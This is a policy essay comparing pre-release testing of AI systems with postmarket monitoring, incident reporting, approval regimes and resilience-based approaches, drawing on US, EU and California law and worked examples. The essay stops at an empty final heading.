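# Incident reporting and postmarket monitoring as complements to the assessment of AI systems before release

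## What is checked before an AI system is released, and what can be watched afterwards

Pre-market assessment is the testing and risk analysis of a product before its maker releases it. Postmarket monitoring is the planned collection and analysis of data on how the product behaves once people are using it. In incident reporting, someone who knows of an event that caused or nearly caused harm reports it to an outside body such as a regulator. These terms come largely from medicine. Clinical trials enrol fairly small groups of selected patients, most of them without other illnesses, so drug regulators keep gathering evidence after approval, when far more people with far more varied conditions take the drug.

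Most formal checking of artificial intelligence (AI) models and systems happens before release. The developer, the organisation that builds and supplies the model or system (the "provider" in EU law), does much of this checking.

### Assessment before release

Developers test both models (the trained programs themselves) and systems (a model plus the instructions, filters and interface through which people use it). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main methods of testing them for misuse. Automated tests give the model a set of questions or tasks and score the results. In red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get harmful output from the model. In an uplift trial, one group of people uses the model and another uses ordinary tools such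 as a search engine, and testers compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for one.

Red-teaming can show that a model will produce instructions for making a toxin, but an uplift trial is needed to show whether those instructions would help someone who can already search the web. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), companies use both their own staff and outside specialists for red-teaming, and summarise the findings in a public system card that accompanies the release.

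The dangers tested for are mostly severe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and "unconstrained autonomy".

Developers interpret test scores in a written risk assessment. It sets out how harm could occur (threat modelling), how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how much the model adds to what people can already do without it (its marginal risk). Many large developers tie the assessment to a published policy, usually called a frontier safety framework. The core of this policy is an if-then commitment that the developer will apply a stated safeguard if tests show that a model has crossed a stated threshold.

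Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In the versions the report compares, Meta commits not to release a model it rates as high risk and to stop developing one it rates as critical. Amazon commits not to publicly deploy a model that exceeds its critical threshold without suitable safeguards. The tests sometimes change what a company does. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Zhang reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of its cyber capabilities.

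### What is voluntary and what the law requires

Frontier safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish them, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of them into law.

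The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets safety requirements for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers guidance on how to comply. For the most advanced models, this guidance covers evaluations, risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by December 2025. South Korea also has a law that sets requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors.

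The United States has no federal counterpart. A draft framework was circulating in late 2026, but nobody had formally introduced it in Congress, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

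According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, California's SB 53 leaves frontier developers largely free to design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. The law also gives public bodies powers to verify what the developers claim.

### Monitoring and reporting after release

Monitoring means that a developer keeps watching its own product after release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the systematic collection of data to detect incidents and to keep enough context to work out why they happened. For a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, a fast filter screens requests and answers as they pass. Conversations that it flags go to a slower, more thorough check. Another program periodically searches the stored logs for failures that the fast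 filter may miss.

The deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, shares responsibility for monitoring the system after release. For health products, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns the developer to track whether the system's behaviour drifts, and a clinic that adopts a professional tool to check that it is safe in the clinic's daily work. Their findings should then shape the requirements and tests for the next version.

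Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "reporting" to mean a formal, one-way channel from someone who knows of an incident to an institution responsible for overseeing AI. They distinguish it from sharing, in which companies exchange information among themselves, and from disclosure, in which an organisation informs the public. Users, doctors and employees may report incidents, as well as developers, and who should report what to whom is among the seven design choices that Wei and Heim identify. Monitoring by a company and reporting to a regulator can therefore each happen without the other.

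"Adverse event" is the medical term for what people in AI policy mostly call an incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which first outlined the approach that SB 53 takes, keeps the medical term and refers to adverse event reporting for AI.

The EU's AI Act treats monitoring (Article 72) separately from the reporting of serious incidents (Article 73). Compulsory reporting remains rare. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York had reporting duties specific to AI. Illinois now has them too. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The two sources seem to disagree about whether illegal content counts as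 an incident, since it may not have hurt anyone.

### From hazard to harm

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. Wei and Heim describe how such events develop as a chain from hazard to harm.

Suppose a developer supplies a general-purpose model to a pharmacy chain, which builds it into an app that answers customers' questions. When a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, the model sometimes reads the figure as kilograms and calculates a dose of painkiller more than twice the right size. This flaw is a hazard, a standing condition that can lead to an incident. Once the app goes live and parents begin to ask about doses, children are exposed to the flaw, which Wei and Heim call a hazardous situation. If the app gives a father the wrong dose but he sees a lower maximum on the bottle's label and follows the label, the event is a near miss. If a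 mother follows the app's advice for two days and her son needs hospital treatment, it is a harm event.

A hazard is a condition, whereas a near miss is an event, and this affects who can find each one. A tester who thought to enter a weight in pounds could have found the flaw before release. The near miss could happen only in use, and perhaps only the father knows about it. Even the harm event may not be linked to the app, because the hospital sees an overdose and may never hear that an app was involved.

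Definitions of "incident" differ. Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions, including those of the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), require that harm has occurred. Wei and Heim use the term more broadly, to include near misses.

Incidents also differ in what goes wrong. The boy's overdose is a safety incident because the system hurt a person; damage to property or the environment would also count as one. If the app gave worse advice to customers who wrote in Spanish, that could be a rights incident, a violation of someone's legal, civil or human rights. If a stranger found wording that made the app reveal other customers' prescriptions, that would be a security incident, in which an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. The leak would also violate the customers' privacy, so one event can fall into more than one category.

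The categories matter because they call for different responses. Sharing details of the dosing flaw would help other developers avoid it, but sharing the trick that unlocks prescriptions could help the next attacker. Wei and Heim add that developers can often patch a security weakness, while safety failures in language models are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself.

Whether anyone discovers the dosing flaw also depends on how they look for it. Passive surveillance means waiting for people or companies to send in reports. The pharmacy might offer a complaint form, but the father might not fill it in. Active surveillance means searching usage data or records without waiting for reports. With access to the app's logs, the developer could find every conversation in which a parent stated a weight and check the dose that followed.

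Drug regulation uses both passive and active monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes voluntary reports from doctors and the public through MedWatch, and it also actively follows certain products, for instance through studies after approval. Public records of AI incidents tend to be passive. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically, but it can find only incidents that journalists have already covered.

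### Release, update and internal use

The word "market" suits drugs better than AI models. A tablet does not change after it leaves the factory. Releasing a model means only that people outside the developer can use it, and the terms of use can vary widely. Zhang describes a scale of access that runs from use only within the company, through services hosted on the developer's servers, to free download.

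A hosted model can change after its release. The developer may update the model itself or the filters and instructions around it, sometimes under the same product name. An assessment from January therefore covers only the January version. The pharmacy app, for example, might handle pounds correctly at launch and acquire the dosing flaw in a spring update. The developer can also watch how customers use the model, cut off their access or shut the model down, which gives it more control than a drug company has over tablets it has already sold.

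Many people use a model through another company's product, as the pharmacy's customers do. They will probably complain to the pharmacy, since its name is on the app. But the pharmacy has little insight into the model, and the model's developer may never hear of the child. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, so that none of them can see them all.

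Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, emphasises that such a release is irreversible. The developer cannot observe who uses the model or recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. If the pharmacy ran such a model on its own computers, the developer would learn of the dosing flaw only if somebody reported it, and a corrected version would help only if the pharmacy installed it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to set more cautious thresholds before release.

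Use can also begin before release, when a developer's own staff use a new model inside the company. Wei and Heim note that a model could harm an employee during training or testing, so incidents can occur before release too. Outsiders have seen little of this stage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that independent evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. The evaluation organisation METR carried out the first assessment from within a developer's internal systems in March 2026. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, carried out another at OpenAI. These assessments were short, involved few evaluators and covered a narrow range of internal activity.

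There are three views on how to divide effort between assessing AI systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. The first is that assessment should stay, with compulsory monitoring and reporting added. The second is that developers should have to prove a system is safe before releasing it. The third is that developers should be largely free to release systems, and the law should intervene when harm appears.

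## The case for adding reporting and monitoring to assessment before release

Supporters of reporting and monitoring want to keep testing AI systems before release, but they object that governments have no regular way to learn what happens afterwards. "Pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough," Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho wrote in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Without a reporting system, they wrote, government "risks flying blind". Companies hold most of the information about how their systems perform in use, and the three researchers doubt that voluntary promises will get companies to share it.

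They cite social media as a precedent. No law required the platforms to monitor or report harms systematically, so in their account policymakers noticed problems such as damage to users' mental health only after these had become crises.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes four obstacles to regulating AI in the United States and argues that reports of actual events would ease each one.

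### Four obstacles, and what a report would change

One obstacle to assessing AI systems before release is that nobody knows all the risks. Some of the uncertainty is about known questions, such as how a model will behave in a hospital, and the rest is about things nobody has thought of, such as an unexpected capability or use. Customers add to both kinds when they fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), because this can weaken its safety features.

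Reporting helps because a regulator can define a reportable event by its result. For example, it can require companies to report any death in which their AI system played a part, without listing the ways a system might kill someone. The FDA's reporting systems for drugs and devices already work this way, and they pick up malfunctions, bad reactions and confusing labels that the agency never named in advance.

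Regulators also know much less than companies do. Gailmard and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warned publicly in 2023 that advanced AI could create biological dangers. He based the warning on unpublished evidence from internal studies with experts. Publicly traded companies tell investors about AI risks, but mostly in general terms, and some exaggerate what their AI can do.

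In an investor filing, a company assesses its own risks at fixed dates and decides which to mention. An adverse event report is instead "triggered by a realized event", which determines when the company must report and what the report must cover. Gailmard and colleagues argue that this leaves the company less discretion and gives the regulator raw information to make its own assessment of the risk.

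Incident reports could also inform the political debate over AI regulation. Lawmakers often treat safety as an obstacle to innovation, which gives companies a reason to resist rules or to lobby for rules that would burden their competitors. With little data, each side relies on ideology. Reports could strengthen the case for new rules by exposing a harm that no law covers, or weaken it by showing that a feared harm is rare. They might also show that existing law is enough, since agencies such as the FDA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can already recall unsafe products.

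Reporting has some support among people who worry about holding back innovation. *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), published by ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, urged Congress to standardise the tracking of AI incidents. Congress had not passed a reporting bill when Gailmard and colleagues wrote a year later.

The last obstacle is money. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone has invested $4 billion in Anthropic. A licensing or auditing agency would need expert staff before it could start work. In a reporting scheme, companies do the first part of the work, and only when something has gone wrong. The government could also use existing offices, sending reports about medical AI to the FDA and reports about AI in aircraft to NASA's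 aviation reporting system.

This is the weakest of the four arguments. Reports are cheap to receive but expensive to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues, who also favour reporting, estimate that the new compulsory scheme for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars to run over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. A scheme for a handful of frontier developers would cost much less than that one, which covers sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, but an agency with $10 million a year could not investigate many events.

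### Voluntary testing and insufficient testing

Critics of pre-market assessment often object that much of it is voluntary. A developer with a frontier safety framework chooses which dangers to test for, what score counts as dangerous, when and for how long to test, and what to publish in the system card. It makes these choices while its competitors prepare their own releases, and a bad result can mean a costly delay. Even honest staff may lean towards the convenient interpretation of an ambiguous score.

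Bommasani and colleagues supply some evidence for this complaint, citing an index that rated 14 large developers on openness in 2024. On average, the developers scored 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them. Outside evaluators do not fully solve the problem, because the developer may pay them, limit their time with the model or restrict what they can disclose. Some companies' terms of service also let them ban researchers who look for safety flaws uninvited. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection from such bans.

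The remedy for voluntary testing is to make it compulsory and have it done by people whom the developer does not choose or pay. A law could require this without setting up incident reporting.

Even if government experts tested every frontier model for months with full access, they would finish before most customers had built anything with it. *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that safety "depends to a large extent on the context and the environment" of use. For example, a model makes no technical error when it writes a polite, accurate email for a criminal, but the criminal may use that email to empty someone's bank account.

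*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains why generative AI is especially hard to test in advance. Developers deliberately leave its purpose open, so testers cannot list all its uses. The same request can produce different answers on different days. People also talk to these systems for months, and an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot may grow too slowly to appear in any test session.

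Both sources also give statistics, but these show what testers had neglected, not what no test could find. According to the committee, 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked only at what the system could do, leaving out how people interact with it and how it affects society. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% took account of interaction between people and AI. These figures are about three years old, and testers could run more studies with people.

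Medicine is a rough test of whether outside review is enough. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some makers may well monitor their products without having filed a plan, but a regulator's involvement before sale had clearly not made planned monitoring normal.

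### How incidents and tests inform each other

Gailmard and colleagues want people to use incident reports to design new tests, and test results to decide what to watch for after release. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* compares this to how hospitals review doctors, with a focused check on their work at first and a continuing one afterwards.

Weidinger and colleagues describe an example in which AI-written code works but users misunderstand it. With some invented details, the loop might run as follows.

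A developer tests a coding assistant on programming problems, using a program to run the assistant's code and check the output. The assistant scores well, and the developer releases it. An office worker then asks it for a script to remove duplicate customer records. The script works, but it treats any two records with the same email address as duplicates. The worker, who cannot read code well, assumes it compares names too. He runs it, and it deletes one record from every married couple who share an email address.

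The original test could not have caught this because the code was correct. The developer's logs contain only the request and the script, so the developer learns of the loss when the worker's employer reports it. The developer then searches its logs for similar requests and finds many people with little programming experience asking for scripts that delete data.

So the developer adds a test of legibility. Before running a script, inexperienced readers say what they think it will do, and the testers count how often they are right. Readers correctly predict what most of the next version's scripts will do, but they still misjudge the ones that change databases. After release, the developer therefore tracks sessions in which the assistant writes code that deletes records, and looks for users who come back asking how to undo the damage.

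The developer can also check the test itself. If legibility scores rise from one version to the next but users lose just as much data, the test is measuring the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues emphasize this comparison, since it is how a laboratory test comes to predict what happens outside the laboratory. Wei and Heim make the related point that incident reports can help to evaluate safeguards.

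Medical device regulation offers a precedent, since reports of failures linked to patients' race informed guidance on whom to include in trials. In AI, some of this feedback from use to assessment already exists. WildBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, takes its tasks from real users' conversations with chatbots.

A developer can learn a good deal from its own logs, and WildBench was built without a reporting law. Reports add information about what happens outside those logs, such as the missing customer records. They can also alert other developers, whose assistants may write equally confusing scripts, whereas a company that improves its product after a private complaint has no particular reason to tell its competitors.

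### How much to require, and where to begin

Advocates of reporting disagree about how much of it the law should require. The mildest official proposal came from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in November 2023. The committee's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) summarises it as a recommendation that the federal government pilot a system that "would allow" developers, deployers and users to report harmful events. The summary mentions no duty to report. The committee's members included executives from Google, Microsoft and IBM and a co-founder of Anthropic.

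Bommasani and colleagues went further in the California report of June 2025, suggesting compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would begin with "a tightly defined set of harms" because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports under trivial ones. The agency in charge would review the reports regularly and widen the list of harms as it learns. The report does not endorse any particular bill.

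Gailmard and colleagues reach a similar design after reviewing 21 studies of American reporting systems and comparing the rules of 11 such systems. They divide reports by severity as well as by who submits them. Companies would have to report a few kinds of serious event, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in the model. Anyone could voluntarily report lesser harms. Gailmard and colleagues would also build revision into the law, for instance through an expiry date that forces legislators to review it. California has revised its data breach law several times, adding biometric data when its theft became a recognised danger.

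Weidinger and colleagues don't propose a specific reporting duty for AI. They write that monitoring "must" accompany testing, but they mainly call for funding and institutions that would make evaluation more scientific.

These four endorsements are not fully independent, because some of the same researchers worked on more than one of them. Ho sat on the advisory committee, advised on the California report and co-wrote the paper with Gailmard. Gailmard and Spence also contributed to the California report. Rishi Bommasani, one of that report's two lead writers, and Deborah Raji, another contributor, also co-wrote the evaluation-science paper.

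Opinion outside that circle is more varied. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national hub for confidential, entirely voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, combines voluntary reporting with a duty to report for all "relevant AI actors". It takes the term from UNESCO, whose definition covers everyone from researchers to end-users, so the duty could extend well beyond developers.

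The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to learn of new harms through reporting and "not through the news". As one of the first steps, it proposes that the government report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. This is also a narrow start, but it limits who reports rather than how serious an incident must be, and it places no new duty on companies.

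Gailmard and colleagues admit that starting with a few grave events could direct scarce resources towards "more speculative harms" while familiar ones such as bias wait. It also conflicts with their own argument from unknown risks, because a short list will contain the dangers its drafters already had in mind. Defining events by outcome avoids much of this, since a death is reportable whatever caused it. But the method suits harms that happen on a particular day, unlike a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. Voluntary reports might catch such cases if somebody recognises them.

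### Does incomplete testing make reporting necessary?

If tests miss some harms, somebody should monitor systems in use, but that alone doesn't justify requiring companies to report to the government. A developer could monitor its own product, fix what it finds, and share what it has learned with other developers. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, gives collective learning and prevention as the purpose of such sharing. Sharing might spread a technical lesson faster than a regulator would, and it needs no legislation.

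Under such an arrangement, though, each company decides what to share, so the complaint about voluntary testing applies here too. The case for compulsory reporting therefore needs both complaints. The limits of testing are a reason to monitor systems in use, and companies' interest in what becomes public is a reason to make them report what they see. Someone who trusts developers to disclose their failures could accept everything Weidinger and colleagues say about testing and still see no need for a reporting law.

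A company keeps some discretion even when the law requires it to report incidents, because its staff must notice the event, decide whether the model contributed to it and judge whether it was serious enough to report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance with such requirements can be low, as with reports of reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works best for risks that reporters themselves want to see fixed. A developer whose product has just injured someone may put other concerns ahead of fixing the problem.

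In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that reports could expose companies to lawsuits, and that this would make a reporting law hard to implement. He preferred a focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. A representative of The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied that a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on what it learned would have proof of its diligence.

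They may both be right, because the same file can show that a company knew about a flaw and that it fixed it. How a court reads the file will depend on how quickly the company made the fix. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent.

Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is tied to standard corrective actions. It also notes that accident investigation has sharply reduced deaths in transport, but only in high-income countries. To decide which reports to act on, a regulator needs to know how many people use each system. Fifty reports about a chatbot with a hundred million users may be less worrying than five about a tool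 used in ten clinics. Gailmard and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and solving it would require companies to provide usage figures as well as reports.

Finally, learning from incidents is acceptable only when the harm from the first one is tolerable. A hospital's report of a child's overdose can protect other children, but a report that a model helped someone release a pathogen would come after the disaster. Supporters of reporting and monitoring therefore still want models assessed for the gravest dangers before release.

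Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that, to encourage testing, the state could exempt a developer from compulsory reporting if it does enough pre-market testing and publishes a summary. This fits poorly with the rest of their case. The exemption would reward careful companies, but if some harms appear only in use, they will appear in well-tested models too, and the exempt developers would have no duty to report them.

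## Two rival views: prove safety first, or act when harm appears

A reporting system works only after someone has been harmed, so it offers little protection against a failure that could kill thousands of people at once. Supporters of approval therefore want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Their main opponents doubt that anyone can show this for a general-purpose model, and would rather prepare society to withstand harm and recover from it.

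### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, begins its case with a drug disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the company shipped 633 crates. A month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory found that the product contained a chemical used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors to collect what was left. More than 100 people died, and in 1938 Congress began requiring companies to provide evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

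Doctors' reports exposed the poison, and inspectors could still recover 234 gallons of it. But a simple test before sale would have prevented every death, and nobody could similarly recall an AI model after its developer had published the weights.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in Fortune that the episode began when Amazon researchers stress-tested Anthropic's newly released Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both for every customer. The government believed that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model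 with hundreds of millions of users. Withdrawing a model prevents future use, but users keep any dangerous knowledge they have already gained from it.

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on evidence from experiments. *Certified Safe* adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for new types of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would first apply to an agency, describing the model, its expected abilities and the security around it. The developer would apply before training because a model can be stolen as soon as it exists. During training, the agency would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the agency would check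 the results. An approved model would come with conditions on its use and instructions for keeping it safe.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, takes the FDA's treatment of the riskiest medical devices as its model. It argues that a regulator with the power to stop a sale gets better information, because the developer has to supply evidence before it can sell. This is probably the best argument for approval over reporting. An approval system keeps a product off the market while evidence is missing, whereas a reporting system leaves it on sale, even if the developer has nothing to report only because it has not looked for harm.

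The institute also claims that the FDA's incident reporting catches fewer risks than its reviews before sale and its monitoring requirements combined. It cites the FDA's database of device reports as evidence, not a study comparing the methods. It still wants developers and deployers to disclose incidents, including near misses, and would begin with light approval requirements that regulators tighten as they learn.

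### What would a developer have to prove?

Approving AI systems before release requires a written definition of "safe." Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the prospects for an approval system in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), and *Certified Safe* cites them on how difficult it is to list every requirement. The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* concludes that the FDA's approach fits particular applications best. For example, a regulator could test whether a pharmacy's app calculates children's doses correctly. But the model underneath the app can also be used to write software or discuss divorce, and identifying all its possible harms in advance may be intractable.

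Supporters of approval have two replies. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require a second approval for high-risk applications, and accepts that general-purpose models may need more monitoring after release than medical devices do. The other reply is to test only for a few extreme dangers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes compulsory outside testing for four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to report incidents in these areas promptly.

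Amodei previously supported laws that mainly required transparency. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could do in cybersecurity. His company would be subject to the tests, but it could afford them more easily than a new competitor.

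*Certified Safe* supports its case with the record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. That record cannot show how much approval contributes to safety, because the FAA also monitors aircraft after approving them. For example, it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024, years after certifying it. The record is therefore better evidence for combining approval with monitoring than for approval alone.

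An approval agency would also need a large budget. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants funding comparable to that of other safety regulators, such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. It is also hard to decide which models the agency should examine. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A threshold based on size or computing power will therefore miss increasingly capable models unless the agency keeps revising it.

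### California's independent verifiers

California has chosen a much weaker measure than approval. Its SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a class of state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for these auditors. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has expert staff and is independent of the companies it assesses.

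In an earlier version of the bill, the verifiers would have certified models that met their requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a bill tracker's summary, suggests that certification might have protected developers in civil suits. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. Without the protection, a favourable audit can't decide a lawsuit, but developers also lose a strong reason to pay for one.

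Supporters of the bill mostly argued that it would help build a profession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) records that the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked having the state set public goals and qualified experts check whether AI systems meet them. The committee also quotes a description of the existing system of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", from an industry letter about a related bill. The committee saw this as a reason to create standards for auditors, since lawmakers had repeatedly tried and failed to require audits. On signing day the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, gave a political reason in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks itself.

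The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless amended. It argued that the seven-member commission the bill then proposed could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and relies instead on working groups that include engineers from competing companies. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

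Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the companies they assess are also their customers. SB 813 lets developers pay verifiers at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of pressure, but a verifier may still hope that the developer will hire it again. Verifiers must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found in any model.

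Other proposals would make verification compulsory. Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers, and a federal discussion draft would require verification twice a year. These audits mainly check whether a developer complies with the law and its own safety framework, so a developer could pass one without showing that its model is safe. A federal approval requirement is further off. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the June 2026 presidential order on testing frontier models is voluntary and cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

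### Resilience instead of permission

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against licensing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. Because its risks are hard to identify before use, they favour resilience, which means preparing for failures so that they do less damage and people recover faster.

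They write that liability is better suited to AI than restrictions before release, but that it is often hard to establish what caused a harm, and that the fear of lawsuits could discourage useful work. They also support "adverse event reporting requirements", early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which they say would help however AI develops. They therefore agree with Gailmard and colleagues on reporting.

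Opposition to any new rules has come more from politicians and industry. In 2025 the US House of Representatives considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Gailmard and colleagues note that the proposal was originally part of a large budget bill. Supporters of a hands-off approach can point to courts, consumer protection law and agencies that can already recall products, but these remedies apply only after someone has connected the harm to an AI system. The parents in the pharmacy example cannot sue if nobody traces the overdose to the app.

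Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical objection to licensing is that it could not be enforced. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Restricting AI to a few licensed companies would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Their moral objection is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by orders of magnitude.

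Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers might justify banning some products. They call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not commit the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the more justification it needs. Nuclear controls met this standard at enormous cost, and they worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

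Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is clearest in cybersecurity. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed repairs faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

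They admit that the earlier transition was painful, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They also concede that governments have done little of what they recommend, because resilience takes money and cooperation from many bodies, while a government can impose a restriction with one order. RAND researchers argue that governments have a selfish reason to act, since a country's ability to manage AI risks could affect how much it gains from the technology.

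This concession weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case more than they acknowledge. Delaying the release of a dangerous model by a few months might add little if the defences existed, but without them the delay could give a hospital time to repair its software. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access might help in the short run, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention for the same reason. They differ from Amodei mainly over whether the government should be able to block a release.

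### Objections to reporting duties

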